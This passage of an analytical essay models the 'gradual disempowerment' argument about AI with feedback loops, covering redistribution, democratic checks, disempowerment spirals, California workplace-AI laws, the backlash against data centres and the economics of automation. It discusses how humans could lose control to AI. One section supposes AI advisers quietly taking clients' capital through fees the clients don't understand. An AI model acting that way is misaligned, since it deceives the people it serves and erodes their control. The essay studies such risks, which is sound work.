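They attribute the change to governments seizing control in the 1970s of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. This is plausible, but they proposed it in reply to a study that challenged Ross's earlier work, and it would be more convincing if someone confirmed it with a different resource.

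If they are right, the revenue loop can't start until a government receives the AI money. While AI profits stay with the companies, the situation resembles oil before the 1970s, and the companies can spend the profits on lobbying. A heavy tax on AI would therefore weaken the lobbying loop and strengthen the revenue loop. The token-tax paper proposes that governments pass such a tax early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens, but the tax would make them less reliant on those citizens' work.

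The oil research is a limited guide to AI, even if its results are correct. Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies became democracies, while the disempowerment argument is largely about democracies whose citizens lose influence they already have. Oil also lacks the link that would close the loop, since a government can't create an oil field by ignoring voters. But oil-rich governments still needed people as soldiers and clerks. A government with capable AI might not, so the oil research could understate AI's effect.

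### Culture and coordination

In the coordination loop, AI-shaped culture makes it harder for people to act together, so they lose the political influence they would need to limit AI's role in culture. The executive summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a version involving the state, in which a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may also acquire AI tools for shaping their beliefs. People would then find it hardest to organise when they most needed to.

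*Memetic Capture* calls culture the substrate in which people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its evidence that recommendation algorithms radicalise political discourse doesn't settle the sign of this link, because radical movements are often well organised. An algorithm could make it harder for a country to reach agreement while helping each faction to mobilise. The sign would then depend on whether limiting AI requires a national consensus or just one determined faction.

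*Gradual Disempowerment* itself suggests that AI could help, for instance through tools for collective bargaining or AI delegates that represent people's interests. If these worked, the link would get a plus sign and the loop would become balancing.

The abstention loop is much shorter. As more of social life passes through AI, people miss more by refusing to use it, so fewer people refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a network effect and compares a possible end state to today's legal system, where people often need a lawyer.

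Network effects are strongest for things like telephones, which are useless to someone whose friends don't have one. They are weaker for much of today's AI-made culture, because people who have never used AI can still listen to an AI-written song or read an AI-written article, so they lose little by not using AI. The disadvantage becomes serious only if parts of culture come to require an AI as a go-between, which the paper presents as a possibility.

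This loop also needs an extra link before it can represent disempowerment. By itself it raises AI use, and it stops once everyone has joined. Telephones spread the same way, and people still decided what to say on them. The modeller has to add the negative link from AI's share of culture to human influence over culture, and defend that link separately.

### The shifted burden

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people lose their wages, taxing AI profits and giving them the money only moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the government through taxes, and the government gains economic power over them because it can stop paying. The payments can replace lost income, but only as long as the state continues to serve its citizens.

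In a diagram, redistribution belongs to three loops:

- Lost income leads to more redistribution (plus), and redistribution reduces the loss (minus). This loop is balancing, and it is the reason for the policy.
- Lost income leads to more redistribution (plus), redistribution weakens citizens' influence over the state (minus), their influence protects human roles (plus), and that protection prevents further loss of income (minus). With two minus links, this loop is reinforcing.
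- Redistribution weakens citizens' influence (minus), and their influence keeps the payments coming (plus). This loop is balancing, but that's no comfort to the citizens, because what it holds down is their own income.

Redistribution may cause less of the damage than automation does. A hypothetical state collects 80 in taxes on wages and 20 in taxes on profits. AI then halves wages, and the state collects 40 from wages and 60 from profits. The share of tax revenue that comes from people's work has dropped from 80% to 40% before any redistribution. If the state then raises another 50 from AI profits to replace the lost wages, the share falls to 40 out of 150, or 27%. Of the total fall of 53 percentage points, automation caused 40 and redistribution about 13.

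A state that refused to redistribute would therefore still lose most of its dependence on its citizens' taxes. Redistribution would reduce that dependence further, though by a smaller amount, and would give the government the power to cut people off. People who own shares in AI companies would be harder to cut off than people who receive a monthly payment, provided the state respects property rights.

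A standard pattern in system dynamics, called "shifting the burden", looks very similar. Someone with a bad back can take painkillers or do exercises. Both reduce the pain, so each forms a balancing loop, but painkillers work within an hour while exercises take months. The person takes the painkillers and skips the exercises, so the back gets weaker and the pain returns worse than before. This creates a reinforcing loop, in which the quick remedy undermines the lasting one.

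Lost income corresponds to the pain and redistribution to the painkillers, but the counterpart of the exercises is much less obvious. One candidate is keeping people economically necessary, but that means giving up some of the benefits of AI, which is a competitive disadvantage. In the paper's other examples, the burden moves again. If the state protects people from harmful AI culture, it gains power over what they may say and hear. If voters get more power over the state, the state becomes more exposed to any influence AI culture has had on them. The standard pattern is a warning against neglecting a remedy that works, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

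### When nothing feeds back

The paper's third reason to expect the three domains to decline together is what it calls general incentives. Businesses adopt AI because it is cheaper, governments because rival states are adopting it, and individuals because they enjoy its company. AI's usefulness is therefore a common driver, an outside cause that moves several variables in the same direction, just as a cold winter raises both heating bills and coat sales without either affecting the other.

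The paper doesn't fully separate this reason from the others. One of its examples of a general incentive, AI companies opposing regulation to protect future profits, is part of the lobbying loop. A modeller would have to move that example to the couplings and keep only the incentives that act within a single domain.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a path based on the economic chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It runs from capable AI to its widespread use, then to people losing paid work, and finally to people being unable to afford basic needs. The path has no feedback loops, since no step affects an earlier one, but it still ends in disaster.

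Much of the argument holds without feedback between the domains. Human influence could still fall in all three at once, without a takeover or conspiracy, and it could fall a long way if AI became good enough at everything. Influence in one domain could do little to restore it in another, since it would be weak in all of them at the same time. But there would be no reason to expect the decline to outlast AI adoption. Protecting human influence over the state would also do nothing for culture, whereas slowing adoption would help in every domain.

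A record of falling influence can't show which account is correct. Suppose human influence over the economy and over the state both start at 100 and always fall by the same amount. In one model, AI pressure causes the whole loss. In the other, each year's loss in one domain causes a further loss, half as large, in the other domain the next year.

| Year | Pressure, common driver only | Influence in each domain | Pressure, with feedback | Influence in each domain |
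|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96 | 4 | 96 |
| 2 | 6 | 90 | 4 | 90 |
| 3 | 7 | 83 | 4 | 83 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 75.5 | 4 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 75.5 | 0 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 75.5 | 0 | 69.9 |
| Long run | 0 | 75.5 | 0 | 68 |

For four years the two models produce identical records of influence, because growing pressure in the first looks just like feedback in the second. They separate only when the pressure stops. Influence then holds steady under the common driver but keeps falling for a while under feedback. (With weaker or stronger links, the later fall would be smaller or larger.)

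Comparing places that adopt AI differently can show the difference, even while adoption continues worldwide. Suppose a court bars AI from government offices in one province, while businesses there keep adopting it at the same rate as businesses next door. If people in that province later keep more influence over the economy than their neighbours do, influence over the state must support influence over the economy. A loop also requires the effect to run the other way, which a second comparison could test using places where only business adoption differs. Observing that people lost influence over the economy first and over the state later isn't enough, because AI may simply have become useful to businesses before governments.

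## What pushes back, and why might it fail?

A model made only of reinforcing loops contains nothing that could bring lost influence back. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that they portray people as onlookers and leave out the feedback that would hinder the decline, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

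This is about half right as a description of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper names many checks, including strikes, regulation, votes, protests and soldiers who refuse orders, but it discusses them mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. Jedlička acknowledges one case, the paper's assumption that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution. The disagreement is therefore about whether the checks will keep working, and a modeller can represent both sides by drawing each check as a loop and stating when it fails.

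### The checks as balancing loops

| Check | Loop | Delay | Stops working when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and boycotts | Harm by companies → (+) strikes and boycotts → (−) harm by companies | Weeks to months | AI can do the strikers' work, and people are a small part of the market |
| Regulation | Loss of human roles → (+) demand for rules → (+) limits on AI → (−) loss of human roles | Years | Evading the rules pays too well, or rival countries don't have them |
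| Voting | Bad government → (+) votes for the opposition → (−) bad government | Until the next election | Politicians no longer control what the state does |
| Protest | Abuses by the state → (+) protest → (−) abuses by the state | Days to months | The state can foresee and prevent protests, and doesn't need the protesters |
| Refused orders | Abusive orders → (+) refusals by soldiers and officials → (−) abusive orders | Hours to days | Machines carry out the orders |
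| Cultural "antibodies" | Harm from a new medium → (+) public wariness → (−) harm from the medium | Years to decades | New harms arrive faster than people learn |
| Failing communities | Spread of a harmful idea → (−) success of communities that hold it → (+) spread of the idea | Generations | AI can spread the idea without a healthy community |

Each loop has one minus link, so all seven are balancing. The delays are rough guesses, because *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about timing beyond calling the growth of cultural antibodies slow and painful.

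Several of the seven checks work for the same reason, which is that the system being checked needs people. Strikes hurt a company because it needs its workers. Refused orders matter because a government needs its soldiers, and harmful ideas die out because they need living people to spread them. If AI removes the need for people, it weakens all of these checks at once. A modeller who treated them as independent would overestimate how safe people are.

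Voting is a partial exception, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Governments court pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners have always lived alongside workers whom the state did need, so their influence is weak evidence that votes would still matter in a state that no longer relied on its citizens' taxes and labour.

Cultural antibodies can fail without weakening. Suppose people take ten years to learn to see through a new kind of manipulation. If a new kind appears every 20 years, they face an unfamiliar one half the time. If one appears every two years, they always face five at once, even though they learn just as fast.

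Regulation has to deter evasion that becomes more profitable as AI improves. If a human review costs a firm $50 and an AI review costs $45, evading a rule that requires human review saves $5 a case. Once the AI review costs $1, evasion saves $49, and the old fine may no longer deter the firm. Lawmakers can raise the fine, but they have to keep raising it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that rules limiting AI will probably serve mostly as stopgaps for this reason, and because countries that reject such rules may become the most powerful.

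### Conflict, resentment and expectation

Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that the table lacks. One is mobilisation: people who lose work or autonomy to AI organise against it. He pairs this with countermobilisation by a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI. In loop form:

- Lost work → (+) organised opposition → (+) limits on AI → (−) lost work.
- Limits on AI → (+) threatened profits and jobs in AI → (+) organised support for AI → (−) limits on AI.

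Both loops are balancing. The first counteracts the loss of human work, and the second counteracts any gains from the first. The loyalists might win, so adding conflict to the diagram doesn't show that people will recover their influence.

Jedlička's historical examples of worker resistance are inconclusive. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. He thinks workers displaced by AI may organise better because many are highly skilled professionals. That would strengthen the link between lost work and opposition, but organised workers would still need something to withhold in order to exert pressure.

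Jedlička also appeals to reactance, the theory in social psychology that people who feel they are losing a freedom they value become motivated to restore it. An AI that tells people what to do could therefore provoke resistance to AI. But reactance depends on feeling the loss. Someone whose income rises every year while her share of influence shrinks may not feel it, and even people who do may like what they are getting. Jedlička also expects some people to prefer the company of AI and defend it politically, and he cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. A model would need both paths from AI use, one to resistance and one to attachment.

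Jedlička also objects that adoption will be uneven. He thinks Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy will produce different outcomes from America's lighter rules, making a single worldwide decline unlikely. To represent this, the same model can be run with different numbers for each country, without adding a loop. A balancing loop would arise if countries learned from one another, so that harm in an early adopter made others more cautious, and a reinforcing loop would arise if they competed, so that an early adopter's success forced others to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition will be stronger, and Jedlička gives little reason to expect otherwise.

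His most original proposal concerns expectations. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. The loop runs from expected AI capability to opposition (plus), from opposition to the pace of development (minus), and from the pace of development back to expected capability (plus). The single minus makes it a balancing loop. Unlike the seven checks in the table, it can act before the loss occurs.

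Suppose AI's share of government decisions rises by 10 percentage points a year, and a parliament takes two years to pass a limit. If parliament starts work on it when the share reaches 30%, the limit takes effect at 50%. If parliament starts at 10%, because voters can see where the trend is heading, the limit takes effect at 30%. By acting on expectations, people offset the delay and use their influence while they still have most of it.

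Expectations can also have the opposite effect, as with the students who gave up on translation and so made automation more likely. People who think AI is inevitable may prepare for it instead of opposing it. Jedlička doesn't predict which reaction will dominate, and he allows that people may ignore the warnings. He also concedes that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. His own mechanisms could therefore lead to the kind of lasting loss he finds implausible in the accounts he criticises.

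### AI that helps people push back

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests AI delegates and bargaining tools. With aids like these, growing AI capability would reduce human influence by replacing people, but also increase it by giving them better tools.

Using AI for bargaining and oversight would create a balancing loop only if people did it more as they lost influence: loss of influence → (+) use of AI for bargaining and oversight → (−) loss of influence. Unlike the pushback from strikes, this loop could get stronger as AI improved.

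An AI negotiator can't create bargaining power for a worker who has none. Suppose a worker produces $50,000 of value a year and could earn $30,000 elsewhere. Her wage will fall somewhere between the two, and a good AI negotiator might raise it from $35,000 to $45,000. If AI then learns to do her job equally well for $20,000, her employer won't pay her more than that. She won't accept less than $30,000, so even a perfect negotiator can't get her a deal.

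AI tools should therefore help most where people still hold something others need, such as votes or property. A voter with a trustworthy AI could check how a 2,000-page law affects her, or find 10,000 others with the same complaint. The loop then depends on whether her AI is as good as the one used by the people she wants to hold to account, and whether it really acts in her interest.

### Disempowerment spirals

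In their 2025 essay *Disempowerment spirals*, Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe a more general way for pushback to fail. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat erodes people's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and erode that capacity further. Their main example is organised crime. A gang can intimidate witnesses and bribe officers rather than defeat a city's police by force, and every success makes the next one easier.

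In a diagram, this takes two loops:

- Threat → (+) response → (−) threat. This is the ordinary balancing loop.
- Threat → (−) capacity to respond → (+) response → (−) threat. With two minus links, this loop is reinforcing.

The balancing loop gets weaker as the thing it protects declines. Suppose a city has 100 detectives who each solve one case a month, and a gang that commits 90 crimes a month. A bribed detective solves nothing, and each unsolved crime earns the gang money for more bribes. If the gang starts with enough money to bribe ten detectives, the other 90 still solve every case, so the gang earns nothing for more bribes. If it can bribe eleven, the city has lost control even though 89% of its detectives are still honest. Those 89 leave one crime unsolved, the gang uses the money to bribe a twelfth detective, and the police fall behind faster every month.

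*Disempowerment spirals* calls this point a critical threshold and argues that it typically comes well before the actor is completely powerless. People could therefore be unable to stop the decline while they still have a great deal of influence. The essay concludes that society should put more effort into catching problems early and less into analysing how they end.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt divide a society's capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing what is wrong), implementation (being able to do something about it) and coordination (getting people to act together). AI could damage each separately. An AI that supplies most of the news could impair reasoning, automated security forces could make protest useless, and distrust could keep people from cooperating. Losing one may be enough to prevent a response, since a public that fully understands the problem still can't fix it if people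 won't work together.

They also observe that the damage is usually broad. HIV usually kills by destroying the immune system, which makes other infections fatal. This suggests that a model should include one stock of response capacity shared by all the checks, instead of a separate stock for each. Voting, regulation and cultural antibodies all require a public that can tell what is happening. If AI weakened that ability, it would weaken all three, even if it did nothing else to elections or laws.

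This gives Kulveit's group a better answer to Jedlička than listing the checks. They can accept that balancing loops exist and that people will use them, and still expect a decline. The answer works only if AI erodes the capacity to respond faster than people rebuild it, and the essay doesn't show that it will. Its examples, such as cults, burnout and toxic companies, are cases where the response is failing. It has less on threats that people noticed and dealt with, which we would need to estimate how often a threat turns into a spiral. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument for their claim that most existential risks work this way. They think the strongest objection may be that humanity was never empowered enough, and was always bad at seeing large threats coming and coordinating against them.

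Jedlička is closer to the gradual disempowerment argument than his criticism suggests. He writes that societies have often corrected themselves, but that nothing guarantees they will do so when facing an AI that thinks better than humans do.

### Laws that keep people in decisions

California offers a recent example of the regulation loop. In September 2025, its legislature passed the first No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human review when employers used automated systems to fire or discipline workers. The bill passed 28 to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly, despite opposition from a business coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying he shared the concern about harm to workers but found the bill "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov.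 Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

Newsom signed a narrower version on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". The vetoed bill had also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Businesses had particularly objected to the rules on contractors, so this looks like partly successful countermobilisation.

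The law keeps a person in the decision to fire a worker, but the company can still give that worker's job to an AI. Another new Californian law covers such replacements but only requires disclosure. From January 2027, companies that carry out mass layoffs because of automation must report how many people are affected and which job functions the technology is taking over, and the state will publish summaries. This could strengthen what Douglas and Cotton-Barratt call reasoning capacity, because people have to know about a loss before they can respond to it.

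A third law goes further within health care, barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. This directly protects a human role, but a tired doctor who approves whatever the AI recommends would satisfy the law's wording while exercising little influence.

### The revolt against data centres

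Opposition to data centres has grown substantially. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of US projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025 (WIRED, *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025). The second period was about a third as long, so the monthly value of blocked or delayed projects rose roughly fivefold.

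Some of this increase may reflect a building boom, since more projects give people more to oppose. The totals also combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed. The $98 billion includes a $17 billion development near Atlanta that a 180-day county moratorium had put on hold.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers give slightly different numbers. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted only 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns on the issue.

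National opinion is similar, though less intense than those results suggest. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The issue still ranked last of five, behind corruption and the cost of living, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, even while voting mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

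All this shows a working balancing loop, but the loop may be protecting something other than human influence. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

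Complaints about noise, water and electricity therefore mostly drive this loop. Companies could weaken the opposition by building quieter data centres that use less water, or by building them where few people live. A permitting bill due for a first Senate vote on 9 November would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, which would address one of the main complaints without changing human influence over AI. But two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so some of the opposition might survive such improvements.

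The link from local bans to the total amount of AI is also uncertain. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect that projects might move to other states. The loop can fail even within one state. Nazzaro and Frazin report that after Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing new permits, the campaign group Public Citizen found that some were still going out, and the state then had to shut down its automatic permit system. An automated process continued despite a politician's order, which is the kind of failure that could weaken the voting check. In this case, someone noticed and officials could still switch the system off.

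### Money on both sides

In the midterm fight over AI, mobilisation and countermobilisation also fed each other. The industry-backed network Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores in his June 2026 congressional primary. The pro-regulation group Public First spent $15 million supporting him and lost. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the defeat mobilised AI safety advocates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after heavy criticism from his employees.

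That last step is an example of the refused-orders check, and it worked because OpenAI needs its staff. If AI did most of their work, OpenAI could more easily ignore their objections.

By the end of the campaign, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future, the industry network, had backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, add that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. Their win rates are therefore weak evidence of whose money was more effective.

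Supporters of regulation also have to get a bill through the House, through the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and past a possible presidential veto, while opponents only have to block it at one of these stages. In a model, this would be a threshold on the link from public demand to federal law, so demand could rise for years without producing a law.

### How fast the loops run

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is enough to reject a model without balancing loops, because people noticed AI, organised against parts of it, stopped projects and changed laws. It is much less clear how quickly these loops work compared with how quickly AI spreads.

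Local opposition can be quick. In Trenton, Ohio, plans for a data centre surfaced in 2025, neighbours collected signatures, and in November 2026, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. State law was slower. In California, the weaker No Robo Bosses Act will take effect almost 22 months after the legislature approved the first one.

The tools that the Californian law regulates had already spread. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that in a 2025 OECD survey, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for managing workers by algorithm, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. These figures support Jedlička's point about uneven adoption. But they come from a single survey, so they show the level of adoption and not its pace, and they include tools much simpler than modern AI. A modeller would need repeated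 surveys of the same firms to tell whether rules are catching up with adoption or falling further behind.

Even a good measurement of today's speed might not hold later, because all of this pushback happened while companies still needed workers and governments still needed taxpayers. Both Jedlička and Kulveit's group would expect people to be able to resist under those conditions, but they disagree about what happens when the need goes away. Comparing occupations could give an early indication. If unions win fewer concessions on AI in jobs where it can already do most of the work, after adjusting for the unions' earlier strength, then the balancing loop is weakening as *Disempowerment spirals* describes. If they win as many or more, Jedlička's case becomes much stronger.

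## Does the economic loop close once the money is counted?

Simple bookkeeping can test one step of the economic argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that when labour's share of national income falls, households can buy less, unless redistribution changes on an unprecedented scale. Production would then follow human wants less closely. But money that stops going to workers goes to somebody else, so the claim depends on who receives it.

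### Every payment has a receiver

The model of the bank account had interest coming in and spending going out, but it left out the bank that pays the interest and the shop that receives the spending. Stock-flow models can omit these, but a stock-flow consistent model must include them. In this method, which the economists Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie set out in their 2007 textbook *Monetary Economics*, every payment has a payer and a receiver, and every loan or deposit is somebody else's debt. A model of the economy can meet that standard, but no model of human influence could, since a voter can lose influence without anyone gaining it.

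Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. AI cuts wages from 60 to 20 and raises profits from 40 to 80.

| Share of profits that households receive | Household income before | Household income after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 96 | 92 |
| 45% | 78 | 56 |

Wages fall by 40 in every row, but households lose nothing in the first, 4 in the second and 22 in the third. The rest of the profit stays in companies or goes to the government in tax. If the government taxed the missing 44 in the last row and paid it out, households would be back at 100.

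So the step from lower wages to weaker human demand needs an assumption about ownership, taxes and retained profits. The condition about redistribution in *Gradual Disempowerment* covers only part of that assumption. In the 90% row, households keep nearly all their income without redistribution because they own the machines.

Which households own them matters too. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) note that the richest 10% of Americans own most of the country's capital. Suppose the richest tenth gets 80% of the profits that reach households, and everyone else earns all the wages. In the 90% row, total household income still falls only from 96 to 92, but everyone else's income falls from 67.2 to 34.4.

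Estimates of labour's actual share differ. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts it at about 60% in the US, and Fornaro and Wolf use the same figure. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, starts from 56% when discussing a fall caused by AI. These estimates differ by more than the 3-point shift that Fornaro and Wolf simulate, so anyone looking for an early effect of AI should use one measure throughout.

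### Who buys the rest?

In the 45% row, households end up with 56, so even if they spend all of it, someone else has to buy the remaining 44. Companies could buy it from one another as new machines:

| Payment | Households | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Profits paid out | +36 | −36 | 0 |
| Household spending | −56 | +56 | 0 |
| New machines | 0 | +44 − 44 | 0 |

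Every row and column sums to zero, so the accounts allow an economy that spends almost half its output on machines, but they also allow a much poorer one. Before AI, households spent 78 and companies spent 22 on machines. Households now receive and spend 56% of output, whatever its level, so spending on machines has to make up the other 44%. If companies keep spending only 22, output falls from 100 to 50, because 22 is 44% of 50.

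Profits are then 80% of 50, or 40. The companies automated to earn more, but their combined profits are the same as before. Sales fall in rounds, as lower sales cut incomes and lower incomes cut sales, but they stop falling at 50 because the orders for machines don't depend on household income.

To avoid the slump, companies would have to double their orders. But a machine is worth buying only if someone will pay for what it makes, so if households' share of spending keeps shrinking, more and more machines have to serve the makers of other machines. For example, a data centre might be used to design chip factories that supply more data centres. This can continue as long as each round of orders is bigger than the last and there is enough energy and land, but if the companies pause, the newest machines have no customers.

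It also requires somebody to keep reinvesting the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible economy that devotes nearly all its activity to AI operations with no human purpose. Shareholders would own those operations on paper and could take the money out, so a modeller has to explain why they don't. Perhaps they have left the decisions to AI managers who always reinvest. The paper also suggests that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case the table would need a third column for AI income and spending.

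The companies behind today's AI investment boom are still betting on sales to people and businesses. *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, puts AI capital spending at about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks high share prices have so far supported US spending more than AI investment has, and he considers AI-driven spending fragile.

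### Wages that rise before they collapse

The wage curve in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people do at work. They simulate four scenarios:

- In business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages and the returns to capital rise roughly together.
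- In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same thing happens over five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation causes an early collapse, but further automation is slow. Wages later recover as capital accumulates.

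*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the mechanism as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while capital accumulation raises them because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer and so more valuable.

A small model shows how the lead can change. It's simpler than Korinek and Suh's. Assume that every task receives an equal share of spending, and that a worker and a machine are equally good at any task both can do. If *K* is the number of machines per worker and *a* is the automated share of tasks, the wage is:

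wage = (*K* × (1 − *a*) / *a*)^*a*

It can't fall below 1, which is what a machine earns once there are more than enough workers for the tasks only people can do.

| Tasks automated | Machines per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2.05 | 60% |
| 60% | 8 | 2.73 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 | 3.03 | 20% |
| 95% | 32 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 99% | 64 | 1.00 | 1.5% |

Labour's share falls at every step, but pay rises by almost half before it collapses, so workers would see no warning in their pay until quite late.

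This path depends on machines becoming able to do practically everything, including the most complex work, and on their doing so faster than capital builds up. If some work stays out of their reach, or if automation is slow, wages may keep rising. Neither condition involves a feedback loop or a shortage of customers, so the collapse isn't evidence that lost wages cause further automation. We also can't infer from the collapse what households can buy, because that depends on who owns the machines.

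### Can people keep power by owning the machines?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doesn't expect people who live off the income from machines they own to stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they own all the capital at the start. He thinks they could stay in charge, and that this is perhaps the nearest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective.

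The best reply comes from an argument about inequality. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes grow at the same rate. This would be bad for people who start with nothing, but humans would still own the capital.

In a stock-flow model, Millidge's argument works only if AI systems can acquire capital. If people own all the capital and nobody else can acquire any, they own 100% of it forever, however fast the economy grows. Competition can move capital from careless owners to shrewd ones, but both are human. If AI systems can hold property and keep 2% of human-owned capital each year, say through fees that their clients don't understand, the human share halves in 34 years, assuming people and AI systems earn equal returns. People may still get richer every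 year. The share halves sooner if people spend some of their returns and the AI systems reinvest all of theirs.

Millidge's conclusion therefore requires some money to leak from humans to a non-human owner. A well-aligned adviser wouldn't take the 2%, and a court that enforced human property rights could order its return. This reply is strong as long as advisers are well aligned and courts enforce those rights, but it treats property rights as constant, and Douglas expects them to change.

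I think the reply is weaker on power than on income. People could own everything and still let AI decide what to build, because their own decisions would earn less. They would influence production through what they bought, but would have little say over the part of the economy that makes machines for machines. Most people also own too little for ownership to replace their wages. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* pointed out that only 7% of US tax returns include rental income and guessed that somewhat more than 1% of Americans could easily live off land rents.

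### Could layoffs feed on themselves?

In February 2026, an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, written as a memo from June 2028, described a scenario in which AI layoffs cause a deflationary spiral. In the scenario, US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies under pressure buy more AI. The essay calls the extra output "ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts but never circulates.

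Albrecht objects that every dollar of output is somebody's income, and he is right about ghost GDP. If the money doesn't go to workers, it goes to owners, who spend it, save it or invest it. Flight adds that output can't rise while every kind of spending on it falls. But these are accounting identities, which also hold in a slump. In the earlier example, they held at 100 and at 50. They rule out an economy that booms without buyers, but they don't guarantee that there will be buyers.

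Three formal models are attempts to go further. The simplest is in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). In an example using numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, seven companies compete. Replacing a $100 worker with $30 of AI saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of her lost income and spends half her income in this industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Only $5 of that falls on the company that replaced her. The cost of fitting AI into each additional job rises by $1 for every percentage point of jobs the company has automated. Each company then automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would make more profit if they each automated 35%.

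They conclude that a tax on each automated job would fix this. In the example, the tax would be $30, which is the loss a company imposes on the others when it automates a job. A universal basic income would support workers and sales, but a company would still save $70 and lose $5 by replacing a worker.

This trap isn't a spiral. Lost sales don't cause more automation, because each company's best choice is 65% whatever the others do. The model also covers a single industry, and in its basic version the owners spend nothing there. If they spent $35 there for every $70 saved, the industry's sales wouldn't fall at all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for such spending in an extension, but think it's unlikely to solve the problem. They also argue that modeling a single industry understates the harm, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. Laid-off workers do, but owners also spend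 money in other industries, so the model could equally overstate the harm.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, does draw the spiral:

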